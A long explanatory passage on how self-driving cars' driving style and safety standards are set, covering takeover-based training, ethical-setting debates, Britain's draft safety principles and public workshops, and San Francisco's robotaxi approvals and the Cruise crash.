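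In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymos, into whether the recall had fixed the fault. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after the company said the repair was complete. Waymo answered that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

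### What a takeover teaches the software

Customers also influence driving style without choosing a setting. Drivers often take control from a supervised system because they dislike what it is doing, and developers can record these takeovers. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team that included researchers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto used such records.

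The team sorted takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find the kinds of scene in which driving style matters, such as overtaking in the opposite lane. Software then picked out the moments when the driver changed speed or direction, and people checked a sample. The researchers did not use the takeovers as preference labels, but they hope to in future.

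This process produced 4,489 clips of driving that annotators had labelled "aggressive". For each scene, the model proposed eight trajectories and received a higher reward the closer each came to the recorded one. Five professional annotators then compared the retrained model's trajectories with the original model's on 199 clips where the original had missed the intended style. They judged the retrained model at least as good in 75% of comparisons, against 65% for a model trained to imitate the same clips. The annotators judged how well each trajectory fitted the requested style, not whether people would prefer to share a road with the car, so the 75% shows only that the training made the model more aggressive.

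In one example from Li and colleagues, the original model stays behind some vulnerable road users while a car approaches in the other lane. The retrained model moves into that lane and passes them, a change Li and colleagues call "more aggressive and efficient". In a second example, both models pass, but the retrained one goes considerably faster. For this part, they report distances from recorded trajectories and judgments of style, but not how much room the car left or how often it would have hit somebody.

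Only people inside the car can take over. If the car stops for the pedestrian at the kerb, as it would with w = 3, the driver may take over to creep past. Her takeover indicates that she wanted a lower w, and the developer can file it under "too conservative". If the car creeps past when the pedestrian wanted it to stop, the pedestrian cannot take over, and her objection reaches the data only if the driver shares it. Drivers often will, since they don't want to hit anyone either, and "too aggressive" takeovers can make the software gentler. But if the car passes a cyclist in a way that frightens the cyclist and feels comfortable to the driver, the driver won't take over.

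Tesla also appears to be adapting its driving system to customers' preferences. IT之家 reports that owners often switch the system off because they dislike its speed, and that the company has shifted its focus from reducing these interventions to training the car to drive as its occupants prefer.

### Buying a car that would sacrifice its owner

Philosophers and psychologists debated whether customers should choose a car's values well before Tesla named a driving profile Mad Max, but they focused mostly on crashes. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 Americans. One was the survey mentioned earlier, about a choice between saving one passenger and saving ten pedestrians. In that survey, 76% approved of a car that saved the most lives, but respondents were much less willing to buy one.

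Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended on how many people it would save, and only 23% supported it when the car could save a single pedestrian. People also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 on a scale up to 100 under such a law, compared with 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often.

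The survey respondents were considering imaginary purchases and had to picture their own certain death. People buying real cars may never think about that. The surveys are less useful for predicting sales than for showing that people want different rules for themselves and for others.

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed that the user should decide how much weight the car gives its passengers' lives compared with other people's. The user would set a knob that runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, and the manufacturer would only carry out the choice. The three thought this would put the moral burden, and much of the legal one, on the person whose life is at stake, since the law often excuses someone who saves herself in an emergency but may not excuse a programmer who decides in advance that a stranger should die.

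The earlier example of passing a cyclist shows what the knob would do. Path P gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist 5, while path Q gives them 4 and 3. If k is the share of the weight that the passenger's risk receives, the costs are

P: k + 5(1 − k) = 5 − 4k

Q: 4k + 3(1 − k) = 3 + k

The two are equal at k = 0.4. Both an egoistic owner and an impartial one (k = 0.5) get P. The cyclist gets the wider pass only from an owner who counts the cyclist's risk as more than 1.5 times their own. The cyclist also cannot know how the owner of the car behind has set the knob.

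### One setting for everyone

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that personal settings would make even selfish owners worse off. They say these settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated. In the invented example below, a car that protects its owner lowers her risk of death by 1 and raises the other owner's by 3.

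| | B's car minimises total harm | B's car protects B |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car minimises total harm** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 7, B: 3 |
| **A's car protects A** | A: 3, B: 7 | A: 6, B: 6 |

If B's car minimises harm, A can lower her risk from 4 to 3 by having her car protect her. If B's car protects B, the same choice lowers A's risk from 7 to 6. B has the same incentives, so both choose protection and face a risk of 6, although each would face only 4 if both cars minimised harm. Even an owner who would like to minimise harm has reason not to, because her risk would be 7 if the other owner chose protection. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm, and that rational owners should welcome this because it lowers their own risk.

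In the table, most of the effect of A's choice falls on B. This weakens one possible defense of the knob, that people have different moral convictions and a liberal state should respect them. That defense would be good if the setting affected only the owner.

The surveys also found a more practical difficulty, that people are reluctant to buy a regulated car. This reluctance makes sense given that a mandate for automated cars would not bind human drivers, who can still swerve to save themselves. An early buyer would mostly meet people who behave like B in the right-hand column, so her own risk would be 7 until enough other cars had the same setting. An automated car could still be the better buy if it crashed much less often, so a mandate would be easier to introduce once the cars clearly did so.

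### From crashes to speed and gaps

Some everyday settings, such as following distance, have the same structure as the table. If a considerate driver leaves a long gap, others can pull into it, so she loses time and they gain it. If everyone follows closely, nobody gets ahead and everyone has less time to brake. A rule for every car could make all drivers better off, much as Gogoll and Müller describe.

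The argument doesn't work as well for pedestrians and cyclists. In the table, A and B each endanger the other, so each gains from a rule that restrains both. A pedestrian has no setting to give up in exchange. Suppose that a pushier style benefits the passenger by 1 and costs a person on foot 3. Someone who is the pedestrian in a share s of such encounters loses, on balance,

3s − (1 − s) = 4s − 1

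This is negative whenever s is below a quarter, so a person who nearly always travels by car is better off even when every car is pushy, and she has no selfish reason to accept a mandatory limit. The case for a limit has to rest on the moral argument that pedestrians should not bear a risk for somebody else's convenience, and a game between car owners cannot replace that argument.

An owner may never be in a crash where her crash setting matters, but a faster driving profile saves her time on every trip, so the temptation to choose it is constant. She also bears some of the added danger herself, which may restrain her. Some preferences, such as how gently the car accelerates on an empty road, hardly affect anyone outside it, so there is little reason to make them uniform.

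For these reasons, a limit on personal settings seems better suited to ordinary driving than a single setting for everyone. The Dutch regulator's 10% margin is such a limit. The driver can still choose to go slower or slightly faster, but she can no longer choose 45 where the speed limit is 30, and because the setting resets, she has to choose to exceed the speed limit again on every trip. One can object that even a 10% margin lets customers exempt themselves from the law, but at least a public authority set the figure, and cyclists' and pedestrians' groups can challenge it.

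Removing the passenger's choice does not by itself protect people outside the car. A robotaxi company can apply one driving style to its whole fleet, which resembles a mandatory setting. But Gogoll and Müller's argument supports a setting that serves everyone's interests, and a company has to attract passengers. Jeffries started taking Waymos downtown once they drove more like her Uber drivers. If enough passengers are like her, a company whose cars keep driving politely will lose fares to rivals whose cars drive more assertively. The companies would then face the same prisoner's dilemma that the knob creates for owners, and a company whose cars drive politely would have good reason to want a regulator to restrain them all.

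## Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the Secretary of State for Transport responsible for deciding how well automated vehicles must drive. Before authorising a vehicle for the road, the minister applies a "self-driving test", which requires the vehicle to be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. The Act also requires a statement of safety principles to guide the minister on what counts as safe. The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 and explained its reasons in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026).

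### Two tests that can disagree

Section 2 of the Act gives the statement two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would be without them.

Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries in 10 million miles, or 10 per million. People who are drunk, distracted or breaking traffic rules drive 2.5 million of those miles and cause 55 of the injuries. Everyone else causes 45 injuries in 7.5 million miles, or 6 per million, and can stand for careful and competent drivers. Here is how three invented fleets would do on the two tests:

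| Fleet | Injuries per million miles | Share of miles replacing human driving | Net change in injuries per million miles | As safe as careful drivers? | Safer roads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 100% | −4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 8 | 100% | −2 | No | Yes |
| C | 6 | 50% | +1 | Yes | No |

The other half of fleet C's miles either replace walking and bus journeys, which the table counts as causing no injuries, or are trips that nobody would otherwise have made. With these figures, a fleet that is as safe as careful drivers makes the roads safer only if more than 60% of its miles replace ordinary human driving.

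The department argues that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. Whether road safety improves depends on how people would otherwise have travelled, which no test of a vehicle can measure. Section 38 of the Act may help, because it requires the minister to assess the fleet's performance every year.

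The second test can also become harder to pass over time. The government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035. If human drivers improved to 5 injuries per million miles and fleet A stayed at 6, fleet A would start to make the roads more dangerous.

### Where the standard came from

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They proposed three possible standards, under which an automated vehicle would have to:

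1. match the safety of a competent and careful human driver
2. match a human driver who is never to blame for an accident
3. be safer overall than the average human driver

With the invented figures, the third standard would accept any rate below 10, while the first would require 6 or less. The second depends on blame so, read literally, it might accept a car that brakes so sharply that other drivers keep running into it.

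Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. In January 2022 the Commissions recommended that the law require the minister to publish a standard, which left the choice to the government.

The previous government then proposed the first standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, but the opponents' reasons differed. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions. Many asked what a careful and competent driver was.

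In British law, the careful and competent driver is already the benchmark for whether a human is driving safely, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026). Every driver is therefore supposed to meet this standard, although many do not.

### The ten draft principles

Under the draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code
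2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate

The minister must "have particular regard" to these principles, so they are factors to weigh, and a vehicle does not have to meet every one. The draft also does not rank them, so it gives developers no guidance on what to do when obeying a road marking would leave a cyclist less room. Motional's rulebook, by contrast, ranks most of its rules to resolve conflicts between them.

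Principle 1 covers speed limits, signs, road markings and temporary restrictions. The Highway Code contains advice as well as law, so complying with the principle takes more than avoiding offences. The principle also includes the Code's exception for crossing a solid line to pass a slow cyclist, but it gives no general permission to break a rule for a good reason. techUK, the technology industry's trade association, calls in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* for the principles to be applied flexibly, with behaviour judged proportionately and in context. The Act separately requires vehicles to travel legally, so this flexibility would suit the Code's advice better than its legal rules.

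The department's outline of principle 7 refers to "vulnerable road users", while the draft statement refers to people "most at risk in the event of a collision". Elsewhere the department writes of those "most at risk of collision", which could mean a different group. A motorist on a busy road may be more likely to have a collision than someone on foot, but the person on foot will usually be hurt more. Under the draft statement's wording, protection depends on how badly a crash would hurt someone, which suits pedestrians and cyclists better.

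The principle is vaguer about how a car should behave, which includes being "considerate" around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, Clinch and Chamberlayne report that their law firm considered this wording weaker than the standard it is meant to express. The firm asked for stronger language and for protection of people on small vehicles that the Highway Code does not yet recognise. Its objection is reasonable because, in the earlier example of a pedestrian at the kerb, both the car that stops and the car that only slows down could be called considerate.

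Under Principle 10, any data on human drivers used as evidence of a vehicle's safety should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should adequately represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. A developer could not rely on a comparison with motorists in Arizona, or with a British average that includes drunk drivers. Applying the principle to the invented figures would lower the benchmark from 10 injuries per million miles to 6.

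Such data will be hard to find, because collision records do not show how many miles sober, attentive and law-abiding people drive without crashing. Law-abiding drivers may also be fairly rare, since many vehicles exceeded the speed limit in the American recordings that Bogdoll and colleagues analysed.

The principle also leaves out skill. A 17-year-old who passed her test last week may be sober, pay attention and obey the rules without being very competent. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a more demanding definition for systems that keep a car in its lane, under which a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

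### Safer overall, but not for pedestrians

Principle 6 is the main protection against a fleet that benefits some people while putting others at greater risk. It requires vehicles to minimise risk to their occupants and other road users, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of ...".

Suppose automated vehicles reduce a city's annual road injuries from 100 to 70, while injuries to pedestrians rise from 20 to 25. Injuries to everyone else fall from 80 to 45. The second test in section 2 is satisfied, because the roads are safer overall. Whether principle 6 is satisfied depends on what "disproportionate" means:

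| Possible meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase for one group while others benefit | 25 against 20 | Breach |
| An increase that is large compared with the benefit to others | 5 more against 35 fewer | Probably no breach |
| An increase in risk per mile walked, if people now walk 30% more | 25 ÷ 1.3 = 19.2, against 20 | No breach |

The department believes that better overall safety "should not come at the expense" of any group. That fits the first meaning, but the word "disproportionate" also allows the second, under which seven avoided injuries to other people can justify one more injured pedestrian. A pedestrian could fairly object that the benefit goes to others. The principle's heading, which refers to better safety "for all", supports her objection, but the explanation beneath it weakens that commitment.

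Counting pedestrian injuries per mile walked is fairer than counting only the total, because people may walk more if they trust the traffic, or less if automated vehicles frighten them. If people walked 20% less and injuries fell from 20 to 18, a city that looked only at the total would count this as progress, even though the risk per mile had risen by an eighth (18 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5, compared with 20).

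Harm to a small group is also harder to detect than a benefit to everyone. If injuries occur independently, the difference between two yearly counts typically varies by chance by about the square root of their sum. For pedestrians that is √45, or about 6.7, so a rise of 5 could easily be chance. The figure for all injuries is √170, or about 13, so a fall of 30 is probably not chance. A city would need about ten times as much data for the same percentage rise among pedestrians to be as clear as the overall fall. The minister could therefore announce the overall improvement years before anyone could show that pedestrians were worse off.

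The example is hypothetical. Waymo reports large reductions in injuries in America, including those to pedestrians and cyclists, and the department cites these figures but cautions that they come from one operator. The draft should still lead to the right decision if a less careful company's results resemble those in the example. In 2025, the department proposed a principle on equality and fairness between groups, which most respondents supported. A limit on each group's risk per mile would express that principle more clearly than the word "disproportionate" does.

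### Why the draft contains no number

Some people suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or a safety record as good as that of the safest few per cent. The department declined because Britain has no self-driving vehicles operating at scale, and small trials in a few places will not produce enough data for a reliable result. Choosing a benchmark is also difficult because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures would also come too late, since the minister must decide on a vehicle before it has driven widely.

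The difficulty is greatest for deaths. Suppose that careful drivers cause one death in every 200 million miles, a figure invented for this example. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicle does better, a developer would need about 600 million miles without a death, three times the average distance between deaths. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years to drive that far.

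This argument is strong against making the target a condition of authorisation, but weaker against using one in the annual assessment, when the fleet will be larger and the minister will be reviewing past performance anyway. Minor injuries and damage claims are more common than deaths and could be measured sooner. The draft could have set a target that applied once the fleet had driven a certain distance, but the department chose not to add any safety outcomes to the two in the Act.

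### A higher bar or an earlier start

The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving. Some respondents to the department's 2025 call for evidence wanted one, because computers do not get tired or drunk and can watch in every direction at once. They considered the ordinary human standard unambitious and thought it might make the public less willing to accept the vehicles. In a survey, the research company DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many of the people it asked.

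The department chose the lower standard. It argues that nobody has defined a higher one, and that respondents associated much the same behaviour with a higher standard as with careful and competent driving. It also says that requirements beyond those in the new international regulation would slow authorisation and delay the benefits to road safety. techUK supports the department and calls the standard "genuinely demanding". One respondent added that very cautious automated vehicles might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively.

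The earlier figures can illustrate the argument about delay. Suppose automated vehicles could replace 100 million miles of human driving a year. Vehicles that meet the careful standard of 6 injuries per million miles could start now and would prevent 400 injuries a year. A stricter standard of 4 injuries per million miles would prevent 600 a year but delay the start by two years.

| Years from now | Injuries prevented by starting now | Injuries prevented by waiting |
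|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 0 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

Waiting is better after six years, but only if the early vehicles never improve. If they would also reach a rate of 4 after two years, waiting prevents no extra injuries later and allows 800 more at the start. So the disagreement depends largely on whether companies would keep improving their vehicles without a stricter rule. They have some reason to, since crashes cost money and drive customers away. But competition can also push companies towards faster and more assertive driving, as the last section described.

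The department does not estimate how long a higher standard would delay deployment, so the number of injuries the delay would cause is unknown. It also treats the choice as one between two fixed standards. The government could let vehicles start at the careful and competent standard and announce that it will require more in a few years. That would keep most of the benefit of an early start while giving developers a reason to improve. The government would still have to define the new requirement, but by then the vehicles' use on British roads would have produced some of the evidence the department says it lacks.

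### Six workshops with drivers and non-drivers

The government also commissioned research into what the public thinks of the standard. DG Cities and the consultancy Reed Mobility wrote the report, the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They used a deliberative method, in which people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views.

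The researchers held six workshops, two each in Leicester, a large city where a third of households have no car; Stirling, a small Scottish city with many commuters; and Acle, a Norfolk village with an older population and few buses. Drivers and non-drivers met separately so that non-drivers could speak without drivers in the room.

| Place | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Leicester | 15 | 14 |
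| Stirling | 15 | 14 |
| Acle and nearby villages | 15 | 11 |
| Total | 45 | 39 |

Participants first talked about road safety, watched a video about automated vehicles, and questioned an expert. The facilitators then introduced the careful and competent standard. In groups, participants sorted cards describing traffic scenarios, worked through a journey to hospital, and sorted kinds of evidence that might show a vehicle was safe. They completed online surveys before and after the workshops.

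The share of respondents who considered the standard a reasonable way to judge automated vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%. The share who agreed that the same standard could apply to humans and machines rose from 55% to 89%.

Many still found the wording vague. One driver in Stirling called it "quite woolly", and some rural drivers preferred "safe and competent". Others wanted to add consideration, common sense or experience. People also disagreed about how high the standard was. In Stirling, some non-drivers equated it with the best 5% of drivers, while another thought half of all drivers already met it.

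Most of the drivers believed that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. They described frequent crashes and impatient drivers, though some wondered whether bad driving was just easier to remember. When the facilitators presented the number of people killed and seriously injured, most participants became more confident in what they already believed. Those who trusted drivers thought the number was small for the amount of driving, while the others thought it was large. A few rural non-drivers changed their minds and decided that most drivers were not careful and competent.

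Participants found it much easier to describe good driving than to set an acceptable rate of injury. They wanted vehicles to anticipate hazards, signal clearly, leave space and suit their speed to the conditions. Rural groups mentioned farm machinery, wildlife and reversing along narrow lanes. Rural drivers wanted vehicles to cross road markings when safety required it, but rural non-drivers wanted them to follow the Highway Code strictly and allowed them to break the law only to avoid an accident.

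Participants agreed almost unanimously that setting the standard was the government's job, and they rejected the idea of companies "marking their own homework". When the final survey asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of 84 people chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real accident data. Only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver, the comparison in the Act.

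### Which findings reached the draft

The draft follows some of these findings closely and others hardly at all.

| What participants wanted | What the draft contains |
|---|---|
| A standard based on how vehicles behave | Principles based mainly on behaviour |
| Consideration for other people | Being "considerate" around people at risk (principle 7) |
| Driving suited to local roads and weather | Principles 4, 9 and 10 |
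| Concrete, measurable criteria | One or two general sentences under each principle |
| Vehicles that explain what they are doing | No such principle; the department would deal with explainability elsewhere |
| Standards that companies cannot let slip | A minimum standard and yearly monitoring |

Respondents to the call for evidence listed many of the same kinds of behaviour, so the matches do not prove that the workshops shaped the draft. The researchers recommended that the statement illustrate careful and competent driving with clear examples, from common manoeuvres to difficult situations. The draft has no examples, so it does not address the complaint that participants made most often.

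The standard that participants accepted also differs from the one in the draft. The researchers report that people accepted the standard only once they understood that it was higher than average driving. A diagram in the workshops presented it as the "golden standard", and the report recommends defining it as the level of the very best drivers. The draft instead uses the standard the law already expects of every human driver, which the department describes only as better than average. The rise in support from 38% to 73% may therefore partly reflect approval of a stricter standard than the government has proposed.

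The workshops can legitimately inform the government's choice of words and the questions it asks next. They showed that the phrase confuses people and that non-drivers see risks that drivers overlook. Motional's survey could not have shown the difference between drivers and non-drivers, because it excluded non-drivers. Unlike an online vote, the workshops also gave people time to hear evidence and explain their reasons.

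The findings cannot show that Britain supports the standard, because the researchers did not recruit a representative sample and say they were not trying to establish what most people think. They recommended testing the statement's language on a nationally representative sample. The 84 participants also cannot consent to a risk on behalf of every pedestrian. The published findings do not report what participants thought of a fleet that made roads safer overall but more dangerous for pedestrians, so they do not support any particular reading of principle 6.

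The authority to accept such a risk has to come from elsewhere, and participants largely wanted the government to decide. Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the Act requires consultation with organisations representing road users, road safety groups and self-driving businesses. Parliament must then approve the final statement. Pedestrians' groups can object at both stages to a word such as "disproportionate", which gives them more influence over the statement than they have over the weights in a company's software.

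### Since the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In mid-October, techUK wrote that the department would analyse the responses. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. A further consultation on the wider rules for automated vehicles was due in 2026, but techUK expected it around the turn of the year.

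Some services may carry passengers before Parliament votes. In April 2026 the government laid regulations for a separate licensing route for automated passenger services, described in the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). In October the London Assembly's transport committee published a report on such services in London. techUK replied that the report gave too little weight to existing safeguards, and that local consent works best when it follows the national framework. A city might reasonably answer that a national average is a poor guide to its own streets, especially if most of the people injured there are pedestrians.

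The international regulation that the department wants to match has passed its main vote but has not yet been legally adopted. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved rules for automated driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations of their kind. Regulation 185, the one Britain plans to use when approving vehicles, can take effect no earlier than about the end of January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

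Regulation 185 requires a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", almost the same wording as the British Act. But it contains few pass-or-fail tests. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on how a manufacturer manages safety, on monitoring after launch, and on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

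The shared wording may therefore stand for different standards. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that Britain proposed in May 2026 on how to read the clause. Each manufacturer would explain how it had defined a competent and careful driver, either by describing a reference driver or by listing behaviours, and would allow for national differences. An approval authority would examine the explanation, but the manufacturer would write the first definition of the standard that its own vehicle has to meet, which is close to what the workshop participants had said they did not want.

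## San Francisco's robotaxis and the dispute over who sets the benchmark

Britain is trying to settle on a safety benchmark before driverless cars arrive in large numbers, but in San Francisco the cars came first. On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger transport in the state, voted to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides anywhere in the city at any hour. The city's transport agencies, fire chief and entire Board of Supervisors had objected but had no vote.

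### Who holds which power

Several public bodies control different parts of a robotaxi service.

| Body | Power over robotaxis |
|---|---|
| NHTSA, the federal regulator | Sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates defects and oversees recalls |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits driverless cars on public roads and approves where and in what conditions they drive |
| CPUC | Permits companies to carry passengers and charge fares |
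| San Francisco | Enforces traffic law and local ordinances, but issues no permits |
| Courts | Decide who pays after a crash and whether an agency acted lawfully |

Los Angeles asked the commission to let cities decide how many robotaxis could operate and where. The commission refused in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's permit, saying that state law gave it authority over passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that authority. It also declined to limit Waymo's hours, area or fleet size. The DMV had already approved driving throughout San Francisco at all times, but its concern was whether each car could drive safely. Neither permit limited how many robotaxis the fire department would have to deal with.

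### What the city and the companies argued

San Francisco asked the commission to keep driverless service out of downtown and peak hours at first, let the fleet grow only in fixed steps, and publish figures on the cars' readiness at least 30 days before each expansion. Commission staff ruled that the city's submission was not a proper protest and treated it as a comment, because a protest may not reopen an earlier order or rest purely on objections to policy.

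The fire department had the most specific complaint. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), presented to the commission three days before the vote, city officials counted almost 600 incidents since driverless service began and cited about 50 written reports from 2023 of cars interfering with firefighters. Some cars had blocked fire engines in their stations or on the way to emergencies, and others had driven into emergency scenes. The officials thought the true number of incidents was much higher, but the companies did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the meeting, "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," as Kerr (2023) reported in *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*.

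Waymo replied that its cars met first responders more than 100 times a day and that nearly all the encounters went smoothly, according to ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*. At that rate, Waymo's cars had about 22,000 encounters between January and the meeting. Even if all 50 written reports concerned Waymo, that would be one for every 440 encounters. But Waymo also said it took ten minutes on average to deal with an unresponsive car, and a fire can double in size in one minute.

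The city was also worried about growth. Cruise had permission for 303 cars in San Francisco and Waymo had 250, and Cruise's chief executive had said the city could handle several thousand of his company's cars. If interference grew in proportion to the number of cars, a tenfold increase in both fleets would raise the number of reports in seven months from 50 to 500, or more than two a day.

Many disability groups sided with the companies. Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion* (2023) reports that San Francisco's LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired urged the commission to approve Waymo's permit. Blind people told the commission that driverless cars let them travel without harassment from human drivers, and organisations for people with epilepsy, multiple sclerosis and spinal injuries also wrote in support. But a car that a blind passenger can use may be inaccessible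 to someone in a wheelchair. The Mayor's Office of Disability joined the city's protest, and SFMTA (2024), the city's transport agency, describes the city's efforts to secure requirements for wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

### A vote without a benchmark

After six and a half hours of public comment, the commission approved both permits by three votes to one. Genevieve Shiroma, who voted against, wanted the companies to first explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer at Cruise until 2021. Mission Local (2023) reports that state law barred him from voting on the company's affairs for only a year.

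Reynolds also acknowledged, in the CPUC's press release (2023), that the commission still lacked the data to compare driverless cars with human drivers. The city had tried that comparison and concluded that Waymo's rate of injury collisions appeared higher than the human average. The commission found that the city had based this conclusion on about 1.9 million miles of driving and apparently two collisions. In one, another driver ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light. In the other, according to Waymo, nothing touched its car. Both Waymo cars had a test driver aboard.

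The commission was right to reject the calculation. With two collisions in 1.9 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1 to 3.8 per million miles. But that was also too little driving to show that Waymo was safer than human drivers. In its 2020 rules for driverless services, the commission had chosen not to set any safety target, so the companies did not have to prove that they met one. The lack of data therefore weakened the city's case for waiting but did not stop the companies from expanding.

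San Francisco asked the commission to suspend the approvals and then to rehear the case. In its application for a rehearing (SFCTA, 2023), it pointed out that the commission had admitted it was concerned about the risks of larger fleets but had attached no conditions to limit or measure them.

### The Cruise accident

A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet during the investigation. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

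Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible, and German law requires something similar of a car that cannot continue lawfully. But a human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety, because officials had not at first seen footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

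The state could act quickly because a company that loses its DMV permit automatically has its commission permit suspended. San Francisco could only go to court, which it did in December 2023 over Waymo's permit, but Waymo's service continued and grew.

### Waymo against the average driver

People who argue about whether robotaxis are safe enough often compare them with different kinds of human drivers. Developers usually choose the average driver, whose crash rate anyone can estimate from public records.

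Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% below the human benchmark, and its rate of crashes reported to the police was 55% below, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They work for Waymo, which funded the research.

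The human crash rate comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. It covers only similar vehicles on similar roads, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Because people do not report every crash to the police, the human injury rate is also adjusted upwards. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, a true rate of 100 appears in the records as 67. A fleet with a rate of 20 is then 80% below the adjusted figure but 70% below the recorded one.

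Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Among these, crashes with an injury were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and those with an airbag deployment were 91% rarer (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists were also significantly rarer. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common, although a small increase in a rare type could go undetected.

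The study is open to the obvious criticism that Waymo wrote it and supplied the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates. Its results are consistent with the study's, but this method cannot show how much safer the cars are. Insurance claims offer another check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have more safety technology, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Insurers have their own reasons to count claims carefully, but Waymo's researchers also helped write the insurance studies.

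Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a prominent critic of the industry's safety claims, has warned against treating fewer injuries as proof of fewer deaths. Waymo's researchers address this concern by limiting their claims to outcomes for which, they say, the company's cars had driven enough miles to reach a statistical conclusion. Those outcomes did not include deaths.

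The average driver is also a low benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's "careful and competent driver" standard is meant to exclude them.

### How many miles it takes to count deaths

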